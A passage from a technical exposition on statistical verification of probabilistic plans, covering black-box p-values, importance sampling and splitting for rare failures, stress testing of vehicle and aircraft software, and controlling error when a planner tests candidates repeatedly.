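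The drawback is that each term requires updating a number for every state. In one standard test case, a server visits N stations in turn, and the number of states grows like N × 2^N. That is about 10,000 states for 10 stations, 21 million for 20 and 32 billion for 30. Storing one eight-byte number per state for 30 stations takes about 258 gigabytes. Programs can shrink some models by exploiting regularities, but not all models have them.

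Numerical methods also cover fewer kinds of delay. The aircraft's hit clock has a fixed minimum of 120 units, which no single exponential delay can represent. A common workaround replaces that minimum with a chain of short exponential stages, but the chain needs 576 stages to keep its standard deviation down to five units. Giving the evasion clock 20 stages of its own would raise the number of combinations to 11,520 for only two clocks in one state of a five-state example.

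Numerical methods can handle models that leave choices open by calculating the highest and lowest p over every possible set of choices. They can also distinguish a p of 0.0499 from one of 0.0501 with little extra computation.

Younes, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2004) compared numerical calculation with sampling for requirements with time limits in *Numerical vs. statistical probabilistic model checking*. They suggest that sampling can be the first choice while a design is still changing, although people often reserve it for models too large to calculate. A sequential test can give a quick answer, with some uncertainty, because it only has to decide which side of a limit p is on. Their 2006 journal version compares uniformisation with sampling both in theory and on case studies.

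A planner could follow the same advice by using sampling to discard weak candidates and numerical computation only to check the one that remains, if the model is small enough and has suitable delays.

### Systems that cannot be sampled at will

Some systems have no usable model, and testers cannot generate new runs of them on demand. *Statistical Model Checking of Black-Box Probabilistic Systems* (Sen, Viswanathan and Agha, 2004) considers large networks built from many vendors' equipment. Engineers may have to deploy such a network before they can measure it, and then they can only observe what it does. For an aircraft, the equivalent would be a fixed set of flight logs.

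An analyst with a fixed set of logs cannot choose a sample size to meet α and β. Sen and colleagues instead compare the observed rate with the threshold and report a *p-value* with the answer. The p-value is the largest probability of getting evidence at least as favourable to the answer if the answer is wrong. If the 201 aircraft runs had been a fixed set of logs, the p-value for "p is at most 0.05" would be the chance of three or fewer failures at p = 0.05, which is about 0.009. For requirements that nest one probability inside another, their program, VeStA, can also return "don't know".

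Sen and colleagues ran VeStA on examples from earlier work, including the polling server and a robot crossing a grid. On the server and a pair of queues, VeStA reached p-values of around 10⁻⁸ in less time than an earlier statistical tool. They acknowledged that VeStA could not guarantee a limit on its error, since the p-value depends on the particular sample, and that in theory sequential tests should need fewer runs for the same confidence.

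Younes, in *Probabilistic Verification for "Black-Box" Systems* (2005), accepted that the problem was real but disputed the analysis. He mainly objected that, for nested requirements, Sen and colleagues treated the p-value as a limit on the probability of a wrong answer. With 201 runs and a threshold of 0.05, a rule that compares the observed failure rate with the threshold declares the plan safe after ten or fewer failures. A plan whose true failure probability is just above 0.05 passes about 58 percent of the time. The p-value would often show that the evidence was weak, but the rule doesn't prevent the error.

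P-values can still be useful despite this objection. If the user decides in advance to act only on p-values of 0.05 or less, checking the 201 logs is an ordinary fixed-size test that allows up to four failures. This test has about a 2.6 percent chance of accepting a plan whose failure probability p is 0.05.

Younes also objected to the speed comparison. Sen had told him that the team chose the reported sample sizes by hand after earlier trials, so the timings left out the time spent finding how many runs were enough. A sequential test determines this number as it runs, so it is misleading to call VeStA faster. This criticism seems fair. According to Legay and Delahaye, a later comparison found that Younes's program, Ymer, was faster than VeStA and made fewer false acceptances.

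Younes also made a smaller correction. Suppose an event is required to have a probability of at least 0.01, and it occurs in 5 of 501 runs. Sen and colleagues' rule rejects the claim that the requirement is met, because the observed rate is just under 0.01. The p-value for rejecting is 0.614, while the p-value for accepting would have been 0.562. Younes's version picks the answer with the lower p-value, here acceptance, but both values are so high that neither answer deserves much trust. Legay and Delahaye write that Younes showed the earlier solution to be incorrect, which is broader than his own claim. He says that this choice of cutoff does not make the method unsound, and he criticizes its treatment of nested requirements more strongly.

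Younes's most useful point for anyone working from flight logs concerns records that end too early. In his example, an event should happen within 100 time units with probability at least 0.9, but the true probability is only 0.63. All 100 records stop before time 50. The event has occurred in 39 of them, and the other 61 are undecided. An analyst who drops the undecided records is left with 39 successes out of 39 and wrongly concludes that the requirement holds, with a p-value of 0.016. Younes instead calculates the p-value for every possible outcome of the undecided records. These p-values range from nearly 0 to nearly 1, which correctly shows that the records are not enough to determine whether the requirement holds.

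Younes describes his black-box method as complementary to sequential testing. He recommends the sequential test when the analyst can simulate the system, because that test gives full control over the probability of a wrong answer.

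## Failures too rare to appear in ordinary simulation

A threshold of 5 percent is lenient by industrial standards. Akella and colleagues write that products such as self-driving cars, factory robots and flight software must be verified to succeed with probability 1 − 10⁻⁴, 1 − 10⁻⁶, 1 − 10⁻⁹ or higher. The zero-failure rule gives the fewest ordinary runs that could support such a claim. When θ1 is small, the rule requires about ln(1/β)/θ1 runs, or 3/θ1 for β = 0.05, so a threshold ten times lower requires ten times as many runs.

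This takes a long time in a realistic simulator. In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) tested the driving software of a commercial truck, and 2,000 simulated runs took just over 26 hours, or about 47 seconds each. The table compares that pace with a fast simulator's.

| Failure probability to rule out (θ1) | Runs needed, with no failures | At 0.1 seconds per run | At 47 seconds per run |
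|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 299 | 30 seconds | 4 hours |
| 10⁻³ | 2,995 | 5 minutes | 39 hours |
| 10⁻⁴ | 29,956 | 50 minutes | 16 days |
| 10⁻⁶ | 2,995,731 | 3.5 days | 4.5 years |
| 10⁻⁹ | About 3 billion | 9.5 years | 4,500 years |

These are minimum figures, because the zero-failure rule rejects many good plans. A test that limits both error rates to 5 percent and distinguishes a failure probability of 0.8 × 10⁻⁶ from one of 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ needs about 67 million runs. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) notes that millions of runs of the actual driving software take a long time even on a computing cluster, and calls for methods designed for rare events, such as importance sampling and splitting.

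### Making failures common, then correcting for it

*Importance sampling* simulates the plan with changed probabilities that make failure more likely. It then weights each failed run by its probability in the original model divided by its probability in the biased simulation. Runs that don't fail count as zero. The estimate of the failure probability p is the total weight divided by the number of all runs. On average it equals the true p if the biased simulation can produce every failure the original model can.

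Take a system with two states, safe and failed, and a single step on which it fails with probability 0.0001. Suppose the simulator raises this to 0.5. About half the runs now fail, each with a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002, so the average is still 0.0001. If q is the biased failure probability, the variance of one run's contribution is

p²/q − p²,

which is 10⁻⁸ for q = 0.5. An ordinary run has a variance of p(1 − p), or about 10⁻⁴, which is 10,000 times as large. To get a standard error of one-tenth of p, the biased simulation needs 100 runs and the ordinary one about a million.

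With q = 1, every run would fail with a weight of exactly 0.0001, and the variance would be zero. But that weight is the failure probability itself, so anyone who can calculate it has no need to simulate. The method is useful when a failure takes several steps, and the probability of each step is known but the overall probability of failure is not.

In the evasive-flight example, a run can fail only if a threat appears in the first 80 units and the hit clock runs out before the limit. The chance of drawing a pair of delays that meets both conditions is about 0.221. Since no other pair can lead to a failure, the simulator can safely draw only these pairs and weight each failed run by 0.221. About 11 percent of the runs then fail, compared with 2.4 percent before, and the variance falls about fivefold.

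### Why loops get in the way

Now let the two-state system take 200 steps, with the same failure probability of 0.0001 on each. The chance of failure is 1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰, or about 1.98 percent. If the simulator uses a failure probability of q on every step, a run that fails on step i has the weight

(0.0001/q) × (0.9999/(1 − q))^(i − 1).

With q = 0.01, the variance is about 84 times lower than in ordinary simulation, but with q = 0.1 it is about 63,000 times higher. At q = 0.1, the weight grows by 11 percent with every step survived. A failure on step 200 therefore has a weight of about 1.25 million, but it occurs in fewer than one in ten billion biased runs. Although the average over infinitely many runs is still correct, in practice these late failures almost never appear, so the estimate is usually too low.

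Two of CIRCA's developers ran into this problem while working on P-CIRCA, the probabilistic version of their planner. *Improving Trust Estimates in Planning Domains with Rare Failure Events* (Potts, Krebsbach and colleagues, 2013) considers plans so safe that a failure might take 10¹² ordinary runs to appear once. P-CIRCA's plans often contain loops, because the world can undo what the system has achieved, or an action can fail and leave the system where it was. P-CIRCA sets one bias for each transition, so a transition inside a loop has the same bias on every pass.

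To fix this, they unroll the loop, which they call *DAGification*, after "directed acyclic graph", a graph without loops. The program traces every path from the starting state for up to k steps. It then creates a new starting state with one transition for each path, leading directly to that path's end. In the two-state example, one transition leads to "failed on step 1", another to "failed on step 2", and so on up to step k. The last leads to "still safe after k steps", where the original loop resumes. Each transition can have its own bias, so late failures no longer have to share a bias with early ones.

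If each state has b possible successors, the program must expand about b^k states, so Potts and colleagues advise keeping k below the base-b logarithm of the number of runs saved. They unroll their own example to k = 100, which takes little computation only because one of the two branches at each step ends in failure, leaving a single path to extend. If both branches continued, 100 steps would give about 10³⁰ paths.

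To predict the benefit for the 200-step system, they assumed that the simulation would miss any path below a certain probability, then calculated how much of the failure probability 50 to 500 runs would capture. They set the biased failure probability to 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9. The predicted error was much lower with DAGification in all three cases, although they note that other settings might not show an advantage.

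In a rough calculation with 500 runs and a bias of 0.1, the expected number of runs still going after 81 steps is below 0.1. The runs will therefore probably miss all later failures, which make up about 59 percent of the failure probability. With a bias of 0.5, the runs will probably all have ended after about 13 steps, missing about 93 percent of the failure probability. Unrolling 100 steps covers the first half of the period, so it can miss no more than about half.

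These predictions come from formulas, and Potts and colleagues were still working on experiments with P-CIRCA. The comparison also favours their method because it uses biases of 0.1 and above, which are poor choices for a loop of 200 steps. With a bias of 0.01 and no unrolling, 500 runs would give a standard error of only about 3.4 percent of the true value. In a later thesis, *Iterative Statistical Verification of Probabilistic Plans*, Potts presents several new ways of unrolling and argues that they bound the error with a reasonable number of runs.

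### Whether an ideal bias exists

Potts and colleagues also offer a proof that a graph without loops always has an ideal bias, which gives every run the same weight, while a graph with loops in general does not. The proof relies on the lemmas that every path contains at least one edge found in no other path and that a graph has no more paths than edges.

Both lemmas appear to be false. Suppose a system can get from its starting state to a middle state in five ways, each through a different intermediate state, and from the middle state to failure in another five ways. This graph has 20 edges and 25 paths, and every edge belongs to five paths. The proof's recipe for the biases is also flawed, because it divides the probability of each path's unique edge by the total failure probability. If the only path to failure has two edges, with probabilities 0.5 and 0.01, the total is 0.005 and the recipe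 gives the first edge an impossible probability of 100. The recipe works when each path is a single transition, as in a fully unrolled graph.

The conclusion about loop-free graphs is still true, and a different argument shows why. Let h(s) be the chance that a run now in state s will end in failure. If the model moves from s to s′ with probability P, the ideal biased probability is

P × h(s′)/h(s).

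These probabilities add up to 1 over all possible next states because h(s) is the average of h(s′) under the original model. Each step multiplies the weight by h(s)/h(s′), so along a whole path everything cancels except h at the start divided by h at the end. Every run ends in a failure state, where h is 1, so every run has a weight of h(start), which is exactly p.

The argument allows loops, but a loop causes trouble when there is a time limit, because h then depends on the time remaining as well as on the state. In the 200-step example, the ideal biased failure probability with m steps left is 0.0001/(1 − 0.9999^m). It starts at about 0.005, doubles to 0.01 with 100 steps left, reaches 0.5 with two steps left and is 1 on the last step, so no single biased probability for the loop can match it throughout. For the aircraft, h also depends on the clock readings.

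This also suggests a way to unroll the model with less computation, because the ideal bias needs one value for each combination of state and remaining steps, not one for each path. A model with five states and 200 steps therefore needs about 1,000 values. But calculating h exactly amounts to calculating p, which would make the simulation unnecessary, so useful methods approximate h.

### Failures that the bias misses

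A badly chosen bias can give an estimate that looks precise but is far too low. Suppose a plan can fail in two ways, each with probability 0.0001, so that p is 0.0002. The testers know about only one of them. Their biased simulation produces the known failure in half the runs but makes the unknown one a hundred times rarer, at one in a million. After 1,000 runs, they will almost certainly have seen only the known failure. Their estimate is about 0.0001, half the true value, with an apparent standard error of 3 percent. In about one in a thousand such sets of runs, the unknown failure does appear. It has a weight of 100, so the estimate jumps to about 0.1.

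*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), which estimates how often language models produce rare outputs, calls this problem *under-coverage*. More runs with the same bias reveal it slowly, because the standard error is calculated only from the sampled weights.

The usual protection is a *defensive mixture*, in which the simulator takes a fixed share of its runs from the original model. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, use one to check whether a controller is safe from a given set of starting conditions. If half the runs come from the original model, no weight can exceed 2. In general, the largest weight W is 1 divided by the share of original runs. With W known, they can put an upper bound on p that holds with probability at least 1 − β:

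p ≤ Z + √(2V ln(2/β)/n) + 7W ln(2/β)/(3(n − 1)),

where Z is the average weighted result and V is its sample variance. They tested the method on a car that has to brake behind another car. The supposedly safe starting conditions assumed braking at 8 metres per second squared, but the simulated car managed only 3. The gap between the bound and the true failure probability shrank roughly in proportion to 1/n, compared with 1/√n for ordinary runs.

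The last term of the bound limits what the method can certify. At 95 percent confidence it is about 8.6W/n, or 17/n when W is 2. Reducing this term below 10⁻⁶ takes at least 17 million runs, whereas the zero-failure rule takes only 3 million ordinary runs. The weighted bound can still be the better choice when p is close to the limit and the user needs an accurate estimate of p.

If nobody suspects a certain way of failing, testers can rely only on runs from the original model to reveal it. If that failure has probability θ1 in each run, they need about 3/θ1 runs for a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once. Importance sampling can need far fewer runs only when the testers have good reason to think that their bias covers every important way of failing.

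### Why the sequential test's bounds don't carry over

In a biased simulation, failures occur at the biased rate instead of p, so a sequential probability ratio test that counted them would reject almost every plan. Replacing the counts with weights doesn't fix the test, because the likelihood ratio needs the probability of each result under θ0 and under θ1, and p alone doesn't determine how often each weight occurs. Dietrich and colleagues make the same point about binomial confidence bounds, which also assume pass-or-fail results. The biased verifier described by Potts and colleagues averages the weights, which doesn't limit α or β unless the verifier adds its own bound.

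One exception is when every failed run has the same weight, as in the aircraft example. The failure probability in the biased simulation is then exactly p/0.221, so the verifier can run the ordinary sequential test on the biased runs with both limits divided by 0.221, comparing 0.181 with 0.272 instead of 0.04 with 0.06. By Wald's formula, the evasive-flight plan would need about 50 runs on average instead of 270, with the same error bounds. If the weights vary but have a known maximum, the verifier can use an anytime-valid test for bounded scores.

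### Choosing a bias automatically

The *cross-entropy method* learns a bias by simulating with an initial one, keeping the runs that failed or came closest to failing, and adjusting the bias so that runs like those become more likely, taking their weights into account. After several rounds it fixes the bias and estimates p from fresh runs. In the 200-step example, failures occur after about 100 steps on average, so the method would settle on a bias of about 0.01 per step, which reduces the variance 84-fold. The best constant bias, about 0.008, reduces it 92-fold. Potts and colleagues expected the method to work well with DAGification, which gives it more transitions to adjust. But it can learn only from the failures it finds, so it can settle on one way of failing and ignore the others.

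When each simulation run takes a lot of computation, a faster approximation of the simulator can guide the choice of bias. *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation* (2026) develops this approach.

For a vehicle following a planned path, a program can use the geometry of the path and nearby obstacles to find likely collisions. Schmerling and Pavone (2016), in *Evaluating Trajectory Collision Probability through Adaptive Importance Sampling for Safe Motion Planning*, simulated an aeroplane flying among obstacles for 13 seconds, with random disturbances and a controller that steers it back towards its path. Their program first finds the nine most likely collisions, such as a wing striking a particular obstacle at a particular moment. For each one, it builds a version of the disturbances that pushes the aeroplane towards that collision. The simulator then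 draws from a mixture of these nine versions and the original disturbances, and adjusts the proportions as results arrive.

The collision probability was about 0.4 percent. With 1,000 runs, the standard error averaged 0.209 percentage points for ordinary simulation and 0.043 for the adaptive method. Ordinary simulation would need about 24 times as many runs to match the adaptive method's precision. The adaptive method gave a usable estimate after 500 runs, in about two seconds, so an aircraft might be able to check a path before flying it. Leaving the proportions fixed gave a similar average standard error, 0.048 percentage points, but in one example the estimate jumped twice when a collision with a very large weight occurred.

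### Splitting runs that get close to failure

*Splitting* keeps the model's probabilities unchanged. It divides the path to failure into levels, and whenever a run reaches a new level, the simulator makes copies that continue from there with fresh random draws. The estimate of p is the product of the fractions of runs that get from each level to the next. Suppose there are four levels and one run in ten passes each. Then p is 10⁻⁴, and 1,000 runs at each level give a standard error of about 19 percent of p. Ordinary simulation with the same total of 4,000 runs would most likely produce no failures.

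Dengler, Budde and Carnevali (2026), in *A Taxonomy of Distance Metrics for Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting*, prefer splitting for models whose delays are not all exponential, because it is much harder to find a good bias automatically for such models. The aircraft model is one of these. Splitting needs an *importance function*, which scores how close a run is to failure. One common choice is the minimum number of transitions needed to reach failure. If the levels are too far apart, most runs die out before reaching failure, and if they are too close together, copying the runs takes too much time.

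Counting the transitions left before failure does not account for the clock readings. In the aircraft example, a threat at time 10 and one at time 79 are both one transition from failure, but the first leaves 190 time units for a hit and the second leaves 121, barely more than the minimum of 120. An earlier method therefore included the clock readings in the score, but then a run scored highly only if it drew a rare combination of delays.

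Dengler and colleagues instead consider which delays are still possible, given how long each clock has been running, and have the simulator redraw the remaining times from that range. This doesn't change p, because the redrawn times follow the correct conditional distribution. They also stop any run that can no longer fail before the time limit, such as an aircraft run with no threat by time 80. They report that these changes made the estimates considerably more accurate on models of failing equipment and a queueing network. But where every delay can take any value from zero upwards, redrawing makes the clock-based score no better than counting transitions.

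Many complex missions share parts, which offers another way to reduce the amount of simulation. *Scenario-Based Compositional Statistical Model Checking for Safety Specifications* (Pomalapally, Raeesi and colleagues, 2026) simulates simple driving scenarios separately, then uses importance sampling to combine the results into estimates for longer scenarios made up of the simple ones. This avoids simulating the same manoeuvre again for each combination.

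### A search for failures is not an estimate

Some methods only try to find failures. In *adaptive stress testing*, a learning program controls the disturbances in the simulation, such as wind or sensor noise. It earns a higher reward for causing a failure, for coming close to one, and for using likely disturbances. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (Moss, Lee and colleagues, 2020) applied this method to software that predicts an airliner's path from its waypoints and the winds. Adaptive stress testing found more failures, and more likely ones, than ordinary simulation or the cross-entropy method. The aim was to find problems that the developers could fix before the software went into service.

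The share of runs that fail in such a search does not measure how dangerous the system is. Warner and colleagues simulated a car cutting in front of the truck while noise distorted the truck's estimate of the car's position:

| Method | Runs | Runs ending in a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary simulation | 2,000 | 0% |
| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | 94.6% |
| Sampling from a trained diffusion model | 300 | 3.1% |

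All three rows concern the same truck software. Raising one setting of the stress test, the learning rate, from 0.0003 to 0.001 cut its collision rate during tuning from 96 to 3 percent. Only the ordinary runs measure p directly, and they put it below about 0.15 percent with 95 percent confidence, for the noise that Warner and colleagues assumed. The searches showed that p is not zero and gave the engineers collisions to study. Stress testing tended to find the same pattern of failure, while the diffusion model, which learns to generate new noise sequences, found more likely and more varied failures.

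A search also reports how likely each failure's disturbances were, as a probability density for that exact sequence. This value can be extremely small even if failure is common, because countless similar sequences also end in failure. Lipkis and Agogino warned in *Discovery and Analysis of Rare High-Impact Failure Modes Using Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling* (2023) that such values can make a system look exceptionally safe.

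They solve this by using the search to build a bias for importance sampling. They tested it on a simple simulated aircraft that drifts in gusts as it approaches a runway and fails if it lands too far to either side. The known failure probability is 4.02 × 10⁻¹³. After 25,000 training runs and 10 million weighted runs, their estimate was 3.25 × 10⁻¹³, with a standard error of 1.38 × 10⁻¹³. Ordinary simulation would need more than a trillion runs, on average, to produce one failure.

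Lipkis and Agogino found that stopping the search before it had learned enough consistently gave estimates that were too low. They suggest also doing ordinary simulation runs, which give an independent upper bound even if none fails. For this aircraft, 10 million ordinary runs without a failure would put p below 3 × 10⁻⁷, a bound about a million times the weighted estimate. The weighted estimate can be trusted only if the search found both ways of missing the runway.

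## Testing candidate plans until one passes

The error bounds described so far apply to one test of one plan. If the planner revises a rejected plan until a version passes, each test is another chance for the verifier to approve a dangerous plan by mistake, so the overall risk grows.

### Generate, test and debug

Younes, Musliner and Simmons (2003) built such a loop around the sequential test in *A framework for planning in continuous-time stochastic domains*. In their example, someone has to take a package from a university in Pittsburgh to an office in Minneapolis by taxi and plane. The package must arrive within 300 minutes, without getting lost, with probability at least 0.9, so the failure threshold θ is 0.1. The plane may fill up, the Minneapolis taxi may be with another customer, and a package that waits too long at an airport may get lost.

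Younes's extended abstract of the paper gives the loop:

1. Generate a first plan, for example by ignoring the uncertainty and solving the simpler problem.
2. Test it, and return it if it passes.
3. Otherwise, use the failed runs to repair the plan, then test the repaired version and return it if it passes.
4. If it fails, compare it with the best plan so far, keep the better one, and go back to step 3.

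The user can interrupt the loop at any time and take the best plan so far. But the loop returns a plan as soon as one passes, so a plan taken by interrupting it has always failed its test. An aircraft that executes whatever the loop returns could be flying a plan that the verifier rejected.

Younes and Simmons (2004), in *Policy Generation for Continuous-time Stochastic Domains with Concurrency*, turned the framework into a working planner called TEMPASTIC. To learn from failed runs, the planner uses all the recorded runs to estimate how often each state follows each other state. Success states get a value of +1 and failure states −1. Every other state gets the average value of the states that follow it, multiplied by a discount factor below 1. An event does harm when it moves the system to a state with a lower value. The planner adds up the changes in value for each event and treats the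 event with the most negative total as the worst bug.

The program then combines failed runs involving that event into a typical failure, averaging the times of the events they share. It uses an ordinary planner to look for a plan that reaches the goal even when things go wrong in this way. In the package example, the worst bug was the plane filling up, so the planner added a step to reserve a seat before leaving the university. The worst remaining bug was losing the package in Minneapolis. The planner added a step to lock it in a safety box until the taxi came back, and this third plan passed.

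### Quick verdicts and quick comparisons

Younes also adapted the sequential test to give a verdict whenever the user interrupts it. After each run, the program calculates the smallest two risks at which Wald's test would have stopped by now. If the two risks are equal and R is the likelihood ratio, each risk is R/(1 + R) for accepting the plan and 1/(1 + R) for rejecting it. The program keeps the verdict with the smallest error found so far. For the evasive-flight plan, R was 0.0522 after 201 runs, so the reported error was 0.0496. In the package example, the reported error for rejecting the first plan fell below 0.01 after 199 runs, which took less than a tenth of a second.

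These reported errors are reliable only when they are small. By Ville's inequality, the chance that a plan with p = θ1 is ever accepted with a reported error of b or less is at most b/(1 − b). This bound is 5.3 percent for b = 0.05, but 67 percent for b = 0.4. With the aircraft's settings, a plan is accepted after a single run without a failure, with a reported error of 0.495, yet a plan with p = 0.06 passes that run 94 percent of the time.

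To compare two plans, the program pairs their runs and counts only the pairs in which one plan succeeds and the other fails. If the plans are equally good, each should win half of these pairs, so the program can apply the sequential test with a threshold of one half. It reuses the runs from verification, so the comparison needs no new simulation. The program always picks a winner, even when the evidence is weak. With δ = 0.01, if a plan wins 30 pairs and loses 10, the program picks it with a reported confidence of only 69 percent, and reaching 95 percent takes a lead of 74 pairs. Weak evidence is good enough for guiding a search, because a wrong choice only wastes time as long as the next candidate still has to pass its own test.

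### Many chances to pass

In their slides on the framework, Simmons, Musliner and Younes call the effect of the consumer's risk "(1−β)-soundness". With β = 0.05, each test of a dangerous plan rejects it at least 95 percent of the time, but this guarantee does not hold for the whole loop of testing plans until one passes.

Suppose that every candidate has p = θ1 and the verifier wrongly accepts each one with the maximum allowed probability, β = 0.05. The chance that it accepts at least one of 20 candidates is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent. A planner that can never produce a safe plan will still eventually get an unsafe one accepted, after 1/β = 20 attempts on average.

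A scheduler settles the choices that a model leaves open, much as a plan does. *Scalable Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (Legay, Sedwards and Traonouez, 2013) criticizes an earlier algorithm that proposed and tested schedulers until one passed, because its repeated tests "will eventually produce erroneous results".

The 64 percent figure is a worst case. If the dangerous candidates all had p = 0.08, each would pass less than 0.1 percent of the time, and the chance that at least one of 20 passed would be less than 2 percent. But a planner that repairs its plans step by step may submit several versions close to the threshold. Neither error bound covers a plan with p = 0.055, which the sequential test accepts about 17 percent of the time. If the planner submits five such plans, the chance that at least one passes is about 61 percent.

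### How many accepted plans are dangerous

As the earlier example of 90 dangerous plans and 10 safe ones showed, the value of an acceptance also depends on how good the planner is. For the general case, let s be the share of candidates that are safe, and suppose that the rest are dangerous. If the verifier makes as many errors as it is allowed, it accepts a fraction s(1 − α) of all candidates correctly and (1 − s)β wrongly. The share of accepted plans that are dangerous is therefore

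(1 − s)β / [(1 − s)β + s(1 − α)].

With both risks at 5 percent, this gives:

| Candidates that are safe | Candidates tested per acceptance, on average | Accepted plans that are dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.2 | 0.6% |
| 50% | 2 | 5% |
| 10% | 7.1 | 32% |
| 1% | 17 | 84% |
| None | 20 | 100% |

After their 201 runs, Younes and Musliner write that they are "95% confident" that the plan's true failure probability is less than 0.06. This correctly describes the method's error rate but is easy to misread as a 95 percent probability that this particular plan is safe enough.

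Bayes' rule shows how far apart the two statements can be. In a choice between p = 0.06 and p = 0.04, the odds that the plan is dangerous are the odds before the test multiplied by the likelihood ratio, 0.0522. If nine candidates in ten are dangerous, the odds fall from 9 to 0.47, which is a probability of 32 percent. This matches the table because Wald's acceptance limit, β/(1 − α), is the same factor that appears in the formula. The 95 percent is right as a probability only if about half the planner's candidates are safe. (The evasive-flight plan itself is not in doubt, since its calculated p is about 2.4 percent.)

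### Bayesian risks and the prior they need

*Acceptance Sampling Plans Based on Conformance Probability* (2024), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, presents the risks people usually want to know. The *Bayesian consumer's risk* is the probability that an accepted lot is bad, and the *Bayesian producer's risk* is the probability that a rejected lot is good. Both depend on how common bad lots are, and the preprint compares them to the predictive values of a medical test, which depend on how common the disease is.

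In its main example, a test rejects 5 percent of good lots and accepts 25 percent of bad ones. If 20 percent of lots are bad, then 6.2 percent of accepted lots are bad and 21 percent of rejected lots are good. If only 4 percent are bad, the same test gives figures of 1.1 and 61.5 percent.

A high Bayesian producer's risk can look alarming even when a test wrongly rejects few lots. The preprint recalculates a 1986 example by the statistician Brush in which 53 percent of rejected lots are good, a result Brush said "should be shocking". But the test rejects only about 17 percent of lots, so 9 percent of all lots are both good and rejected.

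The Bayesian producer's risk, the probability that a rejected plan is safe, can help a planner decide whether to revise the plan or test it again. At the aircraft's settings, if 10 percent of candidates are safe, only 0.6 percent of the rejected ones are safe, so the planner should revise them. If 90 percent of candidates are safe, about 32 percent of the rejected ones are too, and a second test may be more useful than a revision. But retesting gives a dangerous plan another chance to pass, so the verifier has to count it as if it were a test of a new candidate.

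The main objection is that all these figures depend on a prior, and a convenient prior can replace much testing. Suppose a consumer wants to be 95 percent sure that at most 10 percent of the items in a lot are defective. According to the preprint, a consumer with a Beta(1, 9) prior needs to inspect 20 items and find no defects. With the more optimistic Beta(1, 26) prior, three items are enough. Both calculations give the same posterior, Beta(1, 29), so the optimistic prior replaces 17 inspections. A lot with exactly 10 percent defectives would pass the 20-item test 12 percent of the time and the three-item test 73 percent of the time.

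The preprint suggests basing the prior on past inspections, a systematic expert survey, or a default set by policy, and it allows the producer and the consumer to use different priors. Past inspections work well if someone later found out which lots were actually bad. A planner's record usually shows only what the verifier decided. If the verifier accepted 14 candidates in 100 and its error rates were exactly 5 percent, about 10 percent of the candidates were safe. If it accepted five in 100, the record is consistent with a planner that never produced a safe plan. Past success on easy missions may also be weak evidence about a hard one.

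### Limiting the error of the whole loop

A verifier without a defensible prior can instead limit the chance that the loop ever accepts a dangerous plan. This requires fresh runs for every candidate. If the planner repairs a plan to avoid the failures in 201 recorded runs, replaying the same random delays will show few failures, even if new delays would cause as many as before. With fresh runs, the chance of wrongly accepting candidate k is at most its consumer's risk, β_k, whatever happened to the earlier candidates. The chance of a false acceptance anywhere in the loop is then at most the sum β₁ + β₂ + β₃ + ….

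One way to keep this sum within β is to test candidate k with a consumer's risk of

β_k = β/(k(k + 1)).

Since 1/(k(k + 1)) equals 1/k − 1/(k + 1), most terms in the sum cancel, and the total for K candidates is β(1 − 1/(K + 1)), which stays below β however many candidates are tested. The table shows how this affects testing for the aircraft, with β = 0.05 for the whole loop and the producer's risk fixed at 5 percent per test.

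| Test | Consumer's risk | Fewest runs before acceptance | Average runs for the evasive-flight plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single test, no correction | 5% | 140 | 270 |
| Candidate 1 | 2.5% | 173 | 340 |
| Candidate 10 | 0.045% | 364 | 710 |
| Candidate 20 | 0.012% | 427 | 830 |
| Candidate 100 | 0.0005% | 578 | 1,120 |

Even the hundredth candidate needs only about four times as many runs as a single uncorrected test, because the number of runs grows with the logarithm of 1/β_k. Rejecting bad candidates takes only slightly longer than before, since the upper limit on the likelihood ratio rises from 19 to no more than 20. The producer's risk can stay the same because wrongly rejecting a safe plan costs time but does not let a dangerous one through. (Using the exact limit of 1/β_k removes the slight excess over 5 percent that Wald's approximate limits allow.)

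Younes and Simmons's timings also show that lowering the allowed risks of error adds only modestly to verification time. When they reduced both risks a thousandfold, from 0.1 to 0.0001, the time to verify the third package plan rose about fourfold, from 0.18 to 0.70 seconds.

If the planner will submit at most M candidates, the verifier can divide the risk equally. Legay and colleagues use

β_M = 1 − (1 − β)^(1/M)

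for each test, and *Smart Sampling for Lightweight Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (2014) applies the same correction. For 20 candidates and β = 0.05, each test gets a consumer's risk of 0.256 percent, and acceptance takes at least 281 runs. The shrinking schedule is more lenient for the first three candidates and stricter from the fourth onwards. It therefore suits a planner that usually succeeds early, or one with no natural limit on its attempts.

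A *held-out final test* separates the search for a plan from its certification. During the search, the planner can reuse runs, stop tests early and compare candidates on little evidence. Once it chooses a plan, the verifier tests that plan once, with fresh runs and the full consumer's risk. A dangerous plan passes this test at most 5 percent of the time, however many candidates the planner tried. If one candidate in ten is safe and the chosen plan has already passed an ordinary 5 percent test, the final test reduces the chance that an accepted plan is dangerous from 32 percent to about 2.4 percent. It adds about 270 runs for the evasive-flight plan.

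The guarantee holds only if the process ends when a plan fails the final test. If the planner can then propose another plan, the final test is also repeated, and β must shrink with each repetition.

### The plan with the fewest failures

A planner might skip the pass-or-fail tests during its search, give every candidate the same number of runs and choose the one with the fewest failures. This is a reasonable way to choose, but the winner's failure count gives too favourable an estimate of its p.

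Suppose 20 candidates each have a true failure probability of p = 0.05 and are each run 201 times. A candidate fails about ten times on average, but the lowest count among the 20 averages about 4.8. The candidate with the fewest failures therefore appears to have a failure probability of about 2.4 percent, less than half its true value and about the same as the evasive-flight plan's. A test that allows up to four failures in 201 runs would accept any given candidate only 2.6 percent of the time, but there is a 40 percent chance that at least one of the 20 passes. In 201 fresh runs, the selected candidate would fail about ten times on average.

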